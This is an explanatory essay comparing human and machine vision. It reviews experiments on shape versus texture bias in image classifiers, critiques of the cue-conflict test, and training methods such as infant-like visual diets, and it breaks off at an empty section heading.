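# What differences between human and machine vision imply for shared concepts

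## What does it mean to share a concept with a vision model?

Machine vision is the branch of computing that builds programs to recognise what is in a picture. The best of these programs name objects in ordinary photographs about as accurately as people do. Psychologists and computer scientists therefore make finer comparisons of which parts of a picture people and programs rely on, which pictures they get wrong, and which things they treat as alike.

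A concept is a way of grouping things that a person or model uses to recognise, predict and act. Two groupings can match on every familiar case and still differ on unfamiliar ones. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) includes an example, a photograph of a cat altered so that elephant skin fills the cat's outline. People still see a cat, but a standard network of the time ranked "Indian elephant" first, followed by a lemur and a black swan. The same network had classified the original photograph as "tabby cat". People and the network agree on the original picture but not on the altered one, so it is unclear whether they ever shared the concept of a cat.

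### How a model comes to answer "cat"

To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier takes in the grid and returns a probability for every name on a fixed list. Engineers build it as a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the network receives a labelled picture, a formula scores its answer, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Training repeats these steps many times. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures, has 1.3 million of them in 1,000 categories.

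The usual formula, as Vo (2026) sets it out in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, is

loss = −log p(y | I)

where I is the picture, y is the correct label and p is the probability that the network gave to that label. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.30.

The human concept of a cat enters the formula only through the labels, with no description of whiskers, outlines or what cats are. Any property of the pictures that predicts the labels will lower the loss. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) points out that this kind of training approximates the probability of each label given the picture, and that the ideal predictor has a definite value only for pictures that have some chance of occurring. A picture of a cat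 in elephant skin has practically no chance of occurring, so the training objective does not determine the right answer for it. The network's actual answer depends on its design and on what it happened to learn from the data.

Each layer between the pixels and the answer computes a long list of numbers, which is the model's representation of the picture at that layer. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the picture is a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. When two pictures' points lie close together, the later layers receive nearly the same input for both.

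Three families of model recur in comparisons with people. One is the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds wherever its pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and deeper layers respond to parts of objects. The design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern counts as the same wherever it appears. Researchers call such assumptions inductive biases.

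The vision transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer. A picture 224 pixels square yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. At the start of training, the model has no information about which patches are neighbours and must learn this from examples. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) replaced the patches with single pixels, and the transformer still performed well, so even the built-in preference for neighbouring pixels seems dispensable.

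A vision-language model learns from images together with text. The best-known early example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a point in a shared space. The two networks trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. At each step, the model receives 32,768 pictures with their captions and must match each caption to its picture. Training moves the points for matching pairs closer together and the points for mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a picture, a user types in candidate names and the model picks the name whose point is nearest to the picture's. Another design, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a way to avoid the expense of training from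 scratch, takes a trained vision network and a trained language model and adds a small network that converts the output of one into input for the other. In both designs, the training signal for "cat" comes from what people write alongside pictures of cats, which carries much more information than a single label from a list of 1,000.

Whatever a model's design, developers usually test it on pictures set aside at random from the same collection as its training pictures. Out-of-distribution pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes or the elephant-skinned cat, are unlike the data a model was trained on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why the difference matters with a toy example in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, while the moons are smaller and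 always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore give perfect answers: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by position. These rules work equally well on test pictures from the same source, so telling them apart requires a picture that breaks the pattern, such as one with a star in a moon's corner. The plain network in the example had learned to use position. A convolutional network could not have done so, because its design makes position hard to use. Inductive biases therefore help determine which of several equally successful rules a model learns.

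### Five kinds of agreement

The claim that a model "has the concept of a cat" could mean any of five things, some much stronger than others.

- Same labels on ordinary images: the person and the model both call a snapshot of a tabby on a sofa a cat.
- Same cues: both go by the animal's shape, say, and disregard its skin.
- Same errors: both miss the cat half hidden by a curtain, and both spot the one under the table.
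- Same judgements of similarity: given a cat, a fish and a fur hat, both pick out the hat as the odd one.
- Same invariances: for both, the cat stays a cat when the lamp moves to the other side of the room.

A cue is a property of an object, such as its shape or texture, that an observer can use to recognise it. An invariance is a change to the input that does not affect the response.

Agreement on labels is the easiest kind to check, but it guarantees very little. A classifier that recognised cats only by the texture of their fur would make no mistakes on a collection of household photographs in which every cat has ordinary fur and nothing else looks like it. A person would make none either, but the two would be using different cues, which a cue-conflict image (a picture with the shape of one kind of object and the texture of another) would reveal. They would also make different errors on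 harder pictures. The classifier would miss a hairless sphynx that a person would recognise, and it may catch a cat that a person misses because only a blurred patch of flank is visible. Their similarity judgements would differ too, since the classifier would group a cat with a fur hat rather than a fish, while a person might group the two animals. Finally, they would have different invariances. Cutting the photograph into squares and shuffling them would not affect the classifier much, whereas shaving the cat would make the classifier fail but not the person.

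The classifier is imaginary, but people have long made the mistake of inferring a shared method from a shared result. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call this the "same strategy assumption" and illustrate it with rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour. Rats have poor colour vision, and these rats were in fact smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared.

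Comparing two observers' errors reveals more than comparing their scores. Two observers who each get 90 out of 100 pictures right may share all ten of their errors or none. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue in *Beyond accuracy* that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which put a list in order by different steps but always return the same result, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them. This limit is arguably less serious for the question of shared concepts. If a model agreed with people on every picture, however odd, someone who only wanted to classify pictures would have little reason to care how the model did it. It matters more how far the agreement extends beyond familiar cases.

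Judgements of similarity go beyond naming and show how concepts relate to one another. Cognitive scientists cannot read a person's representations directly, as they can a model's, so they infer them from behaviour. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), uses "representational alignment" to mean the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree; "representational similarity" means much the same thing. A common test is the odd-one-out task, in which a participant picks the picture least like the others from a set of three. The same test works on a model if the two pictures with the most similar representations are treated as the pair and the third as the odd one out.

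People also group things at more than one level. Two breeds of dog belong together, and at a coarser level so do a dog and a fish, which look nothing alike but are both animals. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) focuses on these levels because a model can match people at one but not at another. A person and a model can also make the same choice for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) separates visual dimensions such as "round" or "green" from semantic ones such as "related to food". Given a lime, a cucumber and a hammer, both might set the hammer aside, the person because the other two are food and the model because they are green. If a red pepper replaced the lime, the person would still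 have that reason to set the hammer aside, but the model would not.

A model's invariances can differ from people's in two ways. Its representation may change when people see no difference, or stay almost the same when people see an enormous one. The second is harder to look for because there are endlessly many changes to try. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with model metamers, which are synthetic inputs that a model represents almost exactly as it does natural ones. The researchers start from random noise and adjust it step by step until the model's representation matches that of a photograph of a cat, for example. They then ask people what they see. In a network that passes information only forwards, later layers cannot recover a difference that an earlier layer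 has discarded, so if people cannot recognise the metamer, the model has discarded something they need.

We should not expect perfect agreement in any of these comparisons, because people do not agree perfectly with one another. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept Alignment* that one person may think of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, tart one, yet the two can still talk about apples without trouble. A model's agreement with people should be judged against how well two people agree on the same task.

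### What makes a concept a human concept

Freiesleben describes concepts by what they do and leaves aside the long, unresolved philosophical dispute over what they are. In their abstractional role, concepts apply to some things and not to others, as "metro" applies to the systems in Munich and London. In their functional role, they enable whoever has them to do things. A child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has not met before. Having a concept comes in degrees, since she may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one human being uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and hunters 100,000 years ago probably had many concepts that are now lost.

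This standard is easy to meet, and even the fur classifier meets it, because "thing with cat-like fur" is a human concept that anyone can grasp and discuss. The problem is that the classifier's grouping is labeled "cat", a word people use for a different grouping. A stranger case would be a model whose grouping matches none that any person uses, because people would have no word to correct it with. Much of the disagreement over whether networks "learn human concepts" seems to conflate these two cases.

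In Freiesleben's example, a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could rely on features that define the class, such as overall shape. Or it could use reliable signs that people also use, such as shoelaces, equally reliable signs that people do not use, such as fine structures in the texture of knitwear, or accidental features of the data set, such as the background. It could achieve high accuracy on ordinary test pictures with any of these.

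He then asks whether networks represent human concepts. For part of a model to represent a concept, he requires first that it become active when the model receives instances of the concept, and second that removing or altering it remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. A unit that responds to every cat meets the first condition but fails the second if the model still recognizes cats without it. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but that the evidence that single units store them is weak. He also speculates that, among concepts useful for pure prediction, those people do not use probably far outnumber those they do.

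According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world has summaries that are useful for prediction and that many kinds of mind, including human minds, will come to use. Vision models learn from pictures of the same world that people see, but they are built and trained differently, so the matches and mismatches between their groupings and human ones are evidence about whether the hypothesis is true.

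Ontology mismatch occurs when an AI's concepts do not correspond to the human concepts used to state its task or goal. Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need to align their concepts before they can align their values. They cite a classifier that had learned to use "wolf" for the snow in the background of the pictures. A system with that concept could faithfully follow an instruction to look for wolves but report snowfields instead.

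## Do vision models go by texture where people go by shape?

Geirhos and colleagues built 1,280 pictures, including the cat in elephant skin, to test the common assumption that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. A few results did not fit this assumption. Networks could still classify pictures after scrambling had destroyed the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the texture. Brendel and Bethge had also built BagNet, a network that only looks at small windows of a picture. Even with windows of 9 by 9 pixels, which might show some fur but not the outline of a cat, BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, reached 93%.

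### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first removed the texture, testing people and networks on black silhouettes and line drawings of objects that both had recognised in photographs. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was wider for line drawings. These results are hard to interpret because a network trained on photographs might fail on any image so unfamiliar. A cue-conflict image looks more like a photograph, and its shape and texture indicate different objects, so the answer shows which cue the person or network followed.

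The researchers chose 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle, clock and keyboard. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a close-up of skin or fur. For bottles, which have no distinctive surface, it was many bottles filling the frame. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, since a network that can't recognise elephant skin on its own can't show a preference for it.

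They then merged objects with textures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a neural network's responses to it match those to the object photograph in spatial layout and those to the texture photograph in overall statistics. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, so they conflict only in the other 1,200.

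Ten participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to cut short their processing of it. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers asked them to choose the category they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 possible answers to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

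The score is the shape bias:

shape bias = (answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture)

For the cat in elephant skin, the answer "cat" adds to both the top and bottom of the fraction, "elephant" adds only to the bottom, and "bottle" adds to neither. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Deeper and wider networks also showed a texture bias, as did one trained on a different set of photographs.

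In one control experiment, new participants were told to name the texture and ignore the shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) reports that their shape bias fell only to about 70%. People therefore seem to find shape hard to ignore. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues dropped style transfer and cut each texture to the outline of an object, on a white background. People still went by shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. Geirhos and colleagues considered these images harder to interpret and put the result in an appendix. In hindsight, it was an early sign that the size of the effect depended on how the images were made.

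### Where later models stand

The same 1,200 images have since become the standard test of shape bias, and scores on it now span almost the whole range. The most useful recent comparison is *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

| Observer | Shape bias | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
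| Vision-language models that answer questions | 53–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open version of CLIP | 60% | Wolff and colleagues |
| ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights | 87% | Wolff and colleagues |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 99% | Wolff and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 on blurred pictures | 96% | Wolff and colleagues |

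Imagen makes pictures from written descriptions. To use such a model as a classifier, researchers add noise to a picture and check which label best helps the model remove it. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported Imagen's score in 2023 and suggested that it might be explained by learning to generate pictures or by the noise used in that training. The first explanation would have been interesting for the study of human vision, because one old theory holds that people recognise things using an internal model of how images arise.

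Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it and so discards fine detail. When they shrank the test pictures in the same way for OpenCLIP, which does not generate anything, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. Blurring the pictures instead raised it to 96%, the same as people's. An older convolutional network, ResNet-101, reached 80% on blurred pictures with no further training. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on a wider set of distorted pictures from 78% to 72%, which is also the human average, but it still recognised most of them. A model that could recognise cats only by their fur would have failed without that detail, so OpenCLIP must already have been able to recognise objects by shape but relied more on fine detail when it was present.

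Human eyes also blur pictures, and people are especially insensitive to fine detail when they see a picture for only a fifth of a second. The amount of blur that made OpenCLIP's errors most like people's was close to what measurements of human contrast sensitivity predict for that exposure. Part of the gap in the original experiment may therefore come from people seeing less fine detail than the models, rather than from differences in how they processed what they saw.

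*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) repeated the cue-conflict test on models that learn both to classify and to generate. It again reports that generative models lean towards shape, but Wolff and colleagues' result with non-generative controls, such as blurred OpenCLIP, makes the cause uncertain. It also found large differences between object categories, so an average can hide that a model goes by shape for some objects and by texture for others.

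How much vision-language models rely on shape can depend on the question they are asked. Gavrikov and colleagues showed more than 20 of them the cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one. Most chose shape over texture more often than CLIP, which does so roughly 60% of the time, even though many of them use CLIP as their vision component. Asking for a short description instead of a multiple-choice answer, however, changed the results little on average.

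The researchers then varied the prompt, for example by asking the model to identify the primary shape or the texture. They also had a language model search for more effective prompts. Shape bias in InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in how often the model named one of the two correct categories. The search used the test images themselves, so the exact range would probably not carry over to new pictures. But the wording could have had this effect only if information about both cues had reached the language part of the model. Texture prompts generally worked better than shape prompts, and no prompt completely overturned a model's default. People behave similarly when told to ignore shape.

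The commercial systems in that study, GPT-4V and an early Gemini, are several generations old. A newer test, *BareBones* (2026), gives less reason for optimism about shape than the scores in the table. It reduced pictures to silhouettes, with no texture, shading or background, and all 26 vision-language models it tested did badly. Choosing shape over texture when both are present is evidently easier than working from an outline alone.

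### Problems with the measure

Suppose that one model names the shape in 8% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 2%, and that another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. The calculations are

8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 and 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8

so both have a shape bias of 80%. The first model fails on nine images out of ten, and the second on none. This example comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, the most thorough critique of the test so far.

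The same arithmetic means that a model can gain shape bias by getting worse at recognising textures. If it names the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 70%, its shape bias is 22%. If it later names the texture in only 10% of images and still names the shape in 20%, its shape bias rises to 67%. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they stored the weights of convolutional networks at lower and lower numerical precision, which gradually damages a network. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, while shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose.

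Their other objections concern the images. Style transfer defines "shape" and "texture" by the internal responses of a neural network, which may not match what people mean by those words. Kim and colleagues compared how well models did on each category in the cue-conflict images with how well they did on silhouettes and edge drawings. Success with the "shape" cue correlated with success on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the cue seems to carry local contours more than overall form. Success with the "texture" cue also correlated with success on the pure shape pictures, which suggests that some shape had leaked into it. Style transfer also doesn't control how much of each cue ends up in the image. In one example, elephant skin makes a keyboard unrecognisable.

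In a test of whether people could make out the cues at all, 88 participants tried to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. A kappa of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means people agreed no more than expected by chance. A human preference for shape is less informative if people often could not identify the texture.

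The last objection is to the list of permitted answers. A network may rank "rabbit" as the most likely label for an image, followed by "cat". If the scoring includes only a few categories and rabbit is not among them, the network is scored as having answered "cat". Kim and colleagues measured the average accuracy of a set of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks with both lists. With the full list of labels, it was 4% on the shape cue and 21% on the texture cue. With the restricted list, it was 20% and 30%. Dividing the shape accuracy by the sum of the two gives a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one, for the same networks and the same pictures.

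Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents only one cue per image. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the model's full ranking, so a correct first guess scores 1 and a second place scores 1/2. Human agreement is far higher on these images, at 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. On this test, the standard ResNet-50 puts a weight of 0.49 on texture, almost an even split, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from pictures without labels, both favour shape.

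REFINED-BIAS is a better test of whether a model can use each cue, but it never forces a choice between them, so it can't show which cue a model would follow when the two conflict. The shape and texture scores also come from different categories, so a model that happened to be good at recognising corals would look more reliant on texture. Kim and colleagues support their benchmark partly by its agreement with expectations about which training methods should favour shape, but this is weak support because those expectations are themselves disputed.

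### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did not use images in which shape and texture conflict. They object that the original images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more area than the shape. They also point out that the participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

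Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found independent evidence that the background matters. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, they scored 86 models on cue-conflict images before and after removing the texture from the background. Shape bias rose substantially across the models, although the shapes did not change.

Burgert and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories and damaged one kind of information at a time. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, as in the original experiment, but chose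 from a list of names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". The table gives each observer's accuracy on the damaged photographs as a percentage of its accuracy on the undamaged ones.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
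| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 27.6% is the most important number because the imaginary classifier that recognised cats only by their fur would have lost hardly any accuracy from the shuffling, while the older ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and that the cue-conflict test made this look like a dependence on texture. Further tests that damaged two kinds of information at once support this conclusion, since networks did best when only shape was left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

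I would not go as far as the paper's title, though. By the researchers' own measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape, so a smaller loss of accuracy from smoothing does not prove that texture matters less. Shuffling also creates dozens of artificial edges that could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the loss of shape. And the older ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while people lost about 2%, which still suggests that the network relies on texture more than people do.

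People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the overall shape was broken up, yet they almost always chose shape in the cue-conflict test. Someone can prefer a cue when it is available and still do well without it, which is a reason not to read too much into either method. People seem to stand out in this table because they lose little accuracy whichever cue is removed, and CLIP comes close to them in every column.

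The same method gives different results outside everyday photography. For networks that classify medical images, performance tended to drop most when colour was removed. For networks that classify aerial and satellite images, texture mattered much more than it does for everyday photographs, which makes sense because a wheat field has a characteristic surface but no characteristic outline. This variation counts against the idea that convolutional networks have a fixed bias towards one kind of visual cue.

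### Seeing the whole object

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that directly measures whether a model can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts, which none of the tests above does. It uses visual anagrams, sets of 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image generator makes them by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. At each step it computes one change that would make the picture more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture more like an elephant, then applies both together. The two finished pictures contain the same pieces, so counting local features cannot distinguish them.

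There are 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, which would happen about once in 81 attempts by random guessing. ResNet-50 got 17% of the pairs right. A vision transformer trained on labels got 24%, while SigLIP, a vision-language model with the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, got 78%. DINOv2 and another vision-language model, EVA-CLIP, were also near the top, and the best models approached human performance. BagNets, which process only small windows of the image, scored between 1% and 6%, so clues at the borders between pieces are not enough to solve the task.

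Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information in DINOv2's middle layers. The model's score collapsed when each patch could exchange information only with its near neighbours, but barely changed when it could do so only with distant patches. They also compared how the models represent different pictures. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, the representations of two pictures made from the same pieces are close together, but by the last layers, those of two wolves made from different pieces are closer. In ResNet-50, even at the final layer, a wolf is closer to an elephant made from the same pieces than to another wolf.

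This ability is only loosely related to shape bias. Across the 86 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Several kinds of training that greatly raise shape bias barely improved the anagram score. A model can evidently reach a high shape bias by ignoring texture, without getting better at recognizing the shape as a whole.

The anagrams are flat paintings of animals, but shape in the ordinary sense is three-dimensional. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) rendered 100 digital models of objects such as elephants, mugs and telephones from 12 angles each. They covered every view with each of 100 textures, which gave 120,000 combinations. They made two versions of each picture, one with shading and the shadows that parts of the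 object cast on one another, and one that was a flat cut-out. They tested about 130 students and several networks, including ResNet-50 and two vision transformers.

People were much better than any of the networks at naming the shape. Shading narrowed the gap, so some of the texture bias in earlier experiments probably arose because the pictures lacked most of the information about form. But shading helped people mainly with unusual views, such as an elephant from behind, while it helped networks most with typical ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, whereas networks treat it as another surface pattern. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a network that could hardly recognise an elephant from behind might gain little from shading there, however it used shading.

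Better training can apparently give models the shape perception they lack. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested models on a benchmark of three-dimensional shape. DINOv2 and CLIP did much worse than people at every model size. VGGT, which learned from multiple views of the same scenes, reached human level and was less confident on the problems that people found hard.

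### Which part of the claim survives

The convolutional networks of the time, when trained on ImageNet in the standard way, did tend to classify images by surface where people classify them by shape. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the backgrounds, the icons, the brief exposure and the list of permitted answers could all have widened it or changed the scores. "Texture" is probably also too narrow a word, since the shuffling and anagram results fit better with networks that use local structure of any kind, including the contours of small parts.

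It is no longer true in general that vision models go by texture where people go by shape. Shape bias now ranges from about 20% to 99% across models, and blurring the picture or rewording the question can change it greatly in a single model. More importantly, a model that solves 78% of the anagram pairs must represent how the parts of a wolf fit together, which is much closer to the human concept than fur texture is. The clearest remaining differences are in bare silhouettes and in solid objects seen from unfamiliar angles, where people can recognise shapes that most of these models miss.

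## What makes a model rely on shape?

An older ResNet-50 and a recent model that scores well on shape differ in architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), training pictures and objective (the score that training tries to improve), and the newer model is usually far larger. Comparing finished models therefore can't show which difference makes the newer one rely more on shape. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one factor at a time. If architecture were the cause, models built unlike brains might keep unfamiliar concepts whatever they saw, but if the cause lies in the data, more human-like experience could bring their concepts closer to ours.

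### Cropping, blurring and recolouring the training pictures

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, began by testing whether shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, some to classify by shape and others by texture. In one set, each image showed a large letter made of copies of a small one, such as an H built from Ts. Both architectures learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data, so their design does not seem to prevent them from using shape.

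ImageNet training usually shows the network a random crop of each picture, enlarged to full size. The crop can be as small as 8% of the picture's area. A crop of a cat may contain only one ear or a patch of flank, so it often leaves out the cat's outline but nearly always includes fur. In the same study, training on centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

They also distorted the colours of some training pictures, blurred them and added noise, which makes surface detail less reliable. The effects added up, and each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

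| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
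| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The network's shape bias rose because it classified images by shape more than three times as often, not only because it classified fewer by texture. If it had still classified by texture 48.4% of the time, its shape bias would have reached 44%. However, its ordinary accuracy fell by 5.5 points. ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar outlines, so a network that relies less on coat texture will confuse some of them.

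Changing the objective mattered less. SimCLR trains a network without labels by teaching it to represent two altered copies of a picture similarly. The resulting network had a shape bias of 37%, compared with 22% for one trained on labels in the usual way. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40%, so the alterations probably explain the gain. Architecture also mattered little. Replacing convolution with attention, which transformers use to exchange information between image patches, changed shape bias from 23% to 20%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system ranged from 15% to 37%.

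Hermann and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify shape or texture from the internal representations of ordinary networks. Classifiers trained on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape in 78% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 66%. Shape was harder to identify from the layers just before the output. AlexNet evidently computed a good deal of information about shape but used little of it, because predicting ImageNet's labels required little of it.

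These experiments cover the networks of 2020, but newer results also suggest that training matters more than architecture. SigLIP, which learned from captions, far outscored a similar transformer on the anagrams of Doshi and colleagues. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to ordinary training shifts answers on cue-conflict images towards shape. But captions can't be essential, because DINOv2 also did well on the anagrams without learning from any text.

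### Starting with an infant's eyesight

Newborns see a blurred world with weak contrast and hardly any colour, whereas a network usually gets sharp photographs from the start of training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) turns measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 into a training schedule. The schedule imitates the development of acuity (the finest visible detail), contrast sensitivity (the faintest visible difference in brightness) and sensitivity to colour. All three start at the newborn's level and improve together, though contrast sensitivity takes longer to mature than acuity. In the main version, one pass through the training pictures represents two months of life.

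For acuity, the schedule blurs each picture by

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x)

where σ is the width of the blur in pixels, w is the width of the picture and x is the acuity at that age, written as a fraction. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the blur is about 9 pixels at 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels at normal 20/20 vision. For contrast, the program breaks the picture down into waves of light and dark, from broad to fine, and deletes any wave weaker than a threshold that falls with age. For colour, it mixes a grey copy of the picture with the original, starting with grey alone. Early in training, a tabby on a sofa is a grey blob with a strong outline, and its stripes appear only later.

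The researchers tested every network on sharp pictures. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on 1.5 million pictures from 565 categories had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63%. The main version of the schedule raised the shape bias to 70% and the accuracy to 65%. Another version raised the shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by about four points, and the most extreme version raised the shape bias to 90%. The main version also raised shape bias in all eight other architectures they tried, which included vision transformers.

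When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network saw the same kinds of degraded picture in random order, shape bias was lower. The order of the pictures therefore increases shape bias beyond the effect of their variety. Simulating only immature contrast sensitivity gave a shape bias of 73%, while simulating only immature acuity gave 41%, hardly above ordinary training. Earlier researchers had concentrated on blur, which leaves faint, broad surface patterns in the picture. The contrast threshold removes these patterns and keeps strong outlines.

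The researchers chose these versions of the schedule partly for their shape bias on the cue-conflict images, so other tests are better evidence. One test uses scenes arranged to form a hidden shape. The most extreme version named the hidden shape in 36% of these images, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on style-transferred pictures, which has a high shape bias. People find this task easy. The main version was also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on pictures with severe noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on pictures with severe loss of image quality. Its accuracy under one strong adversarial attack, which deliberately alters pictures to cause errors, rose from 11% to 39%.

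### Joining up fragments

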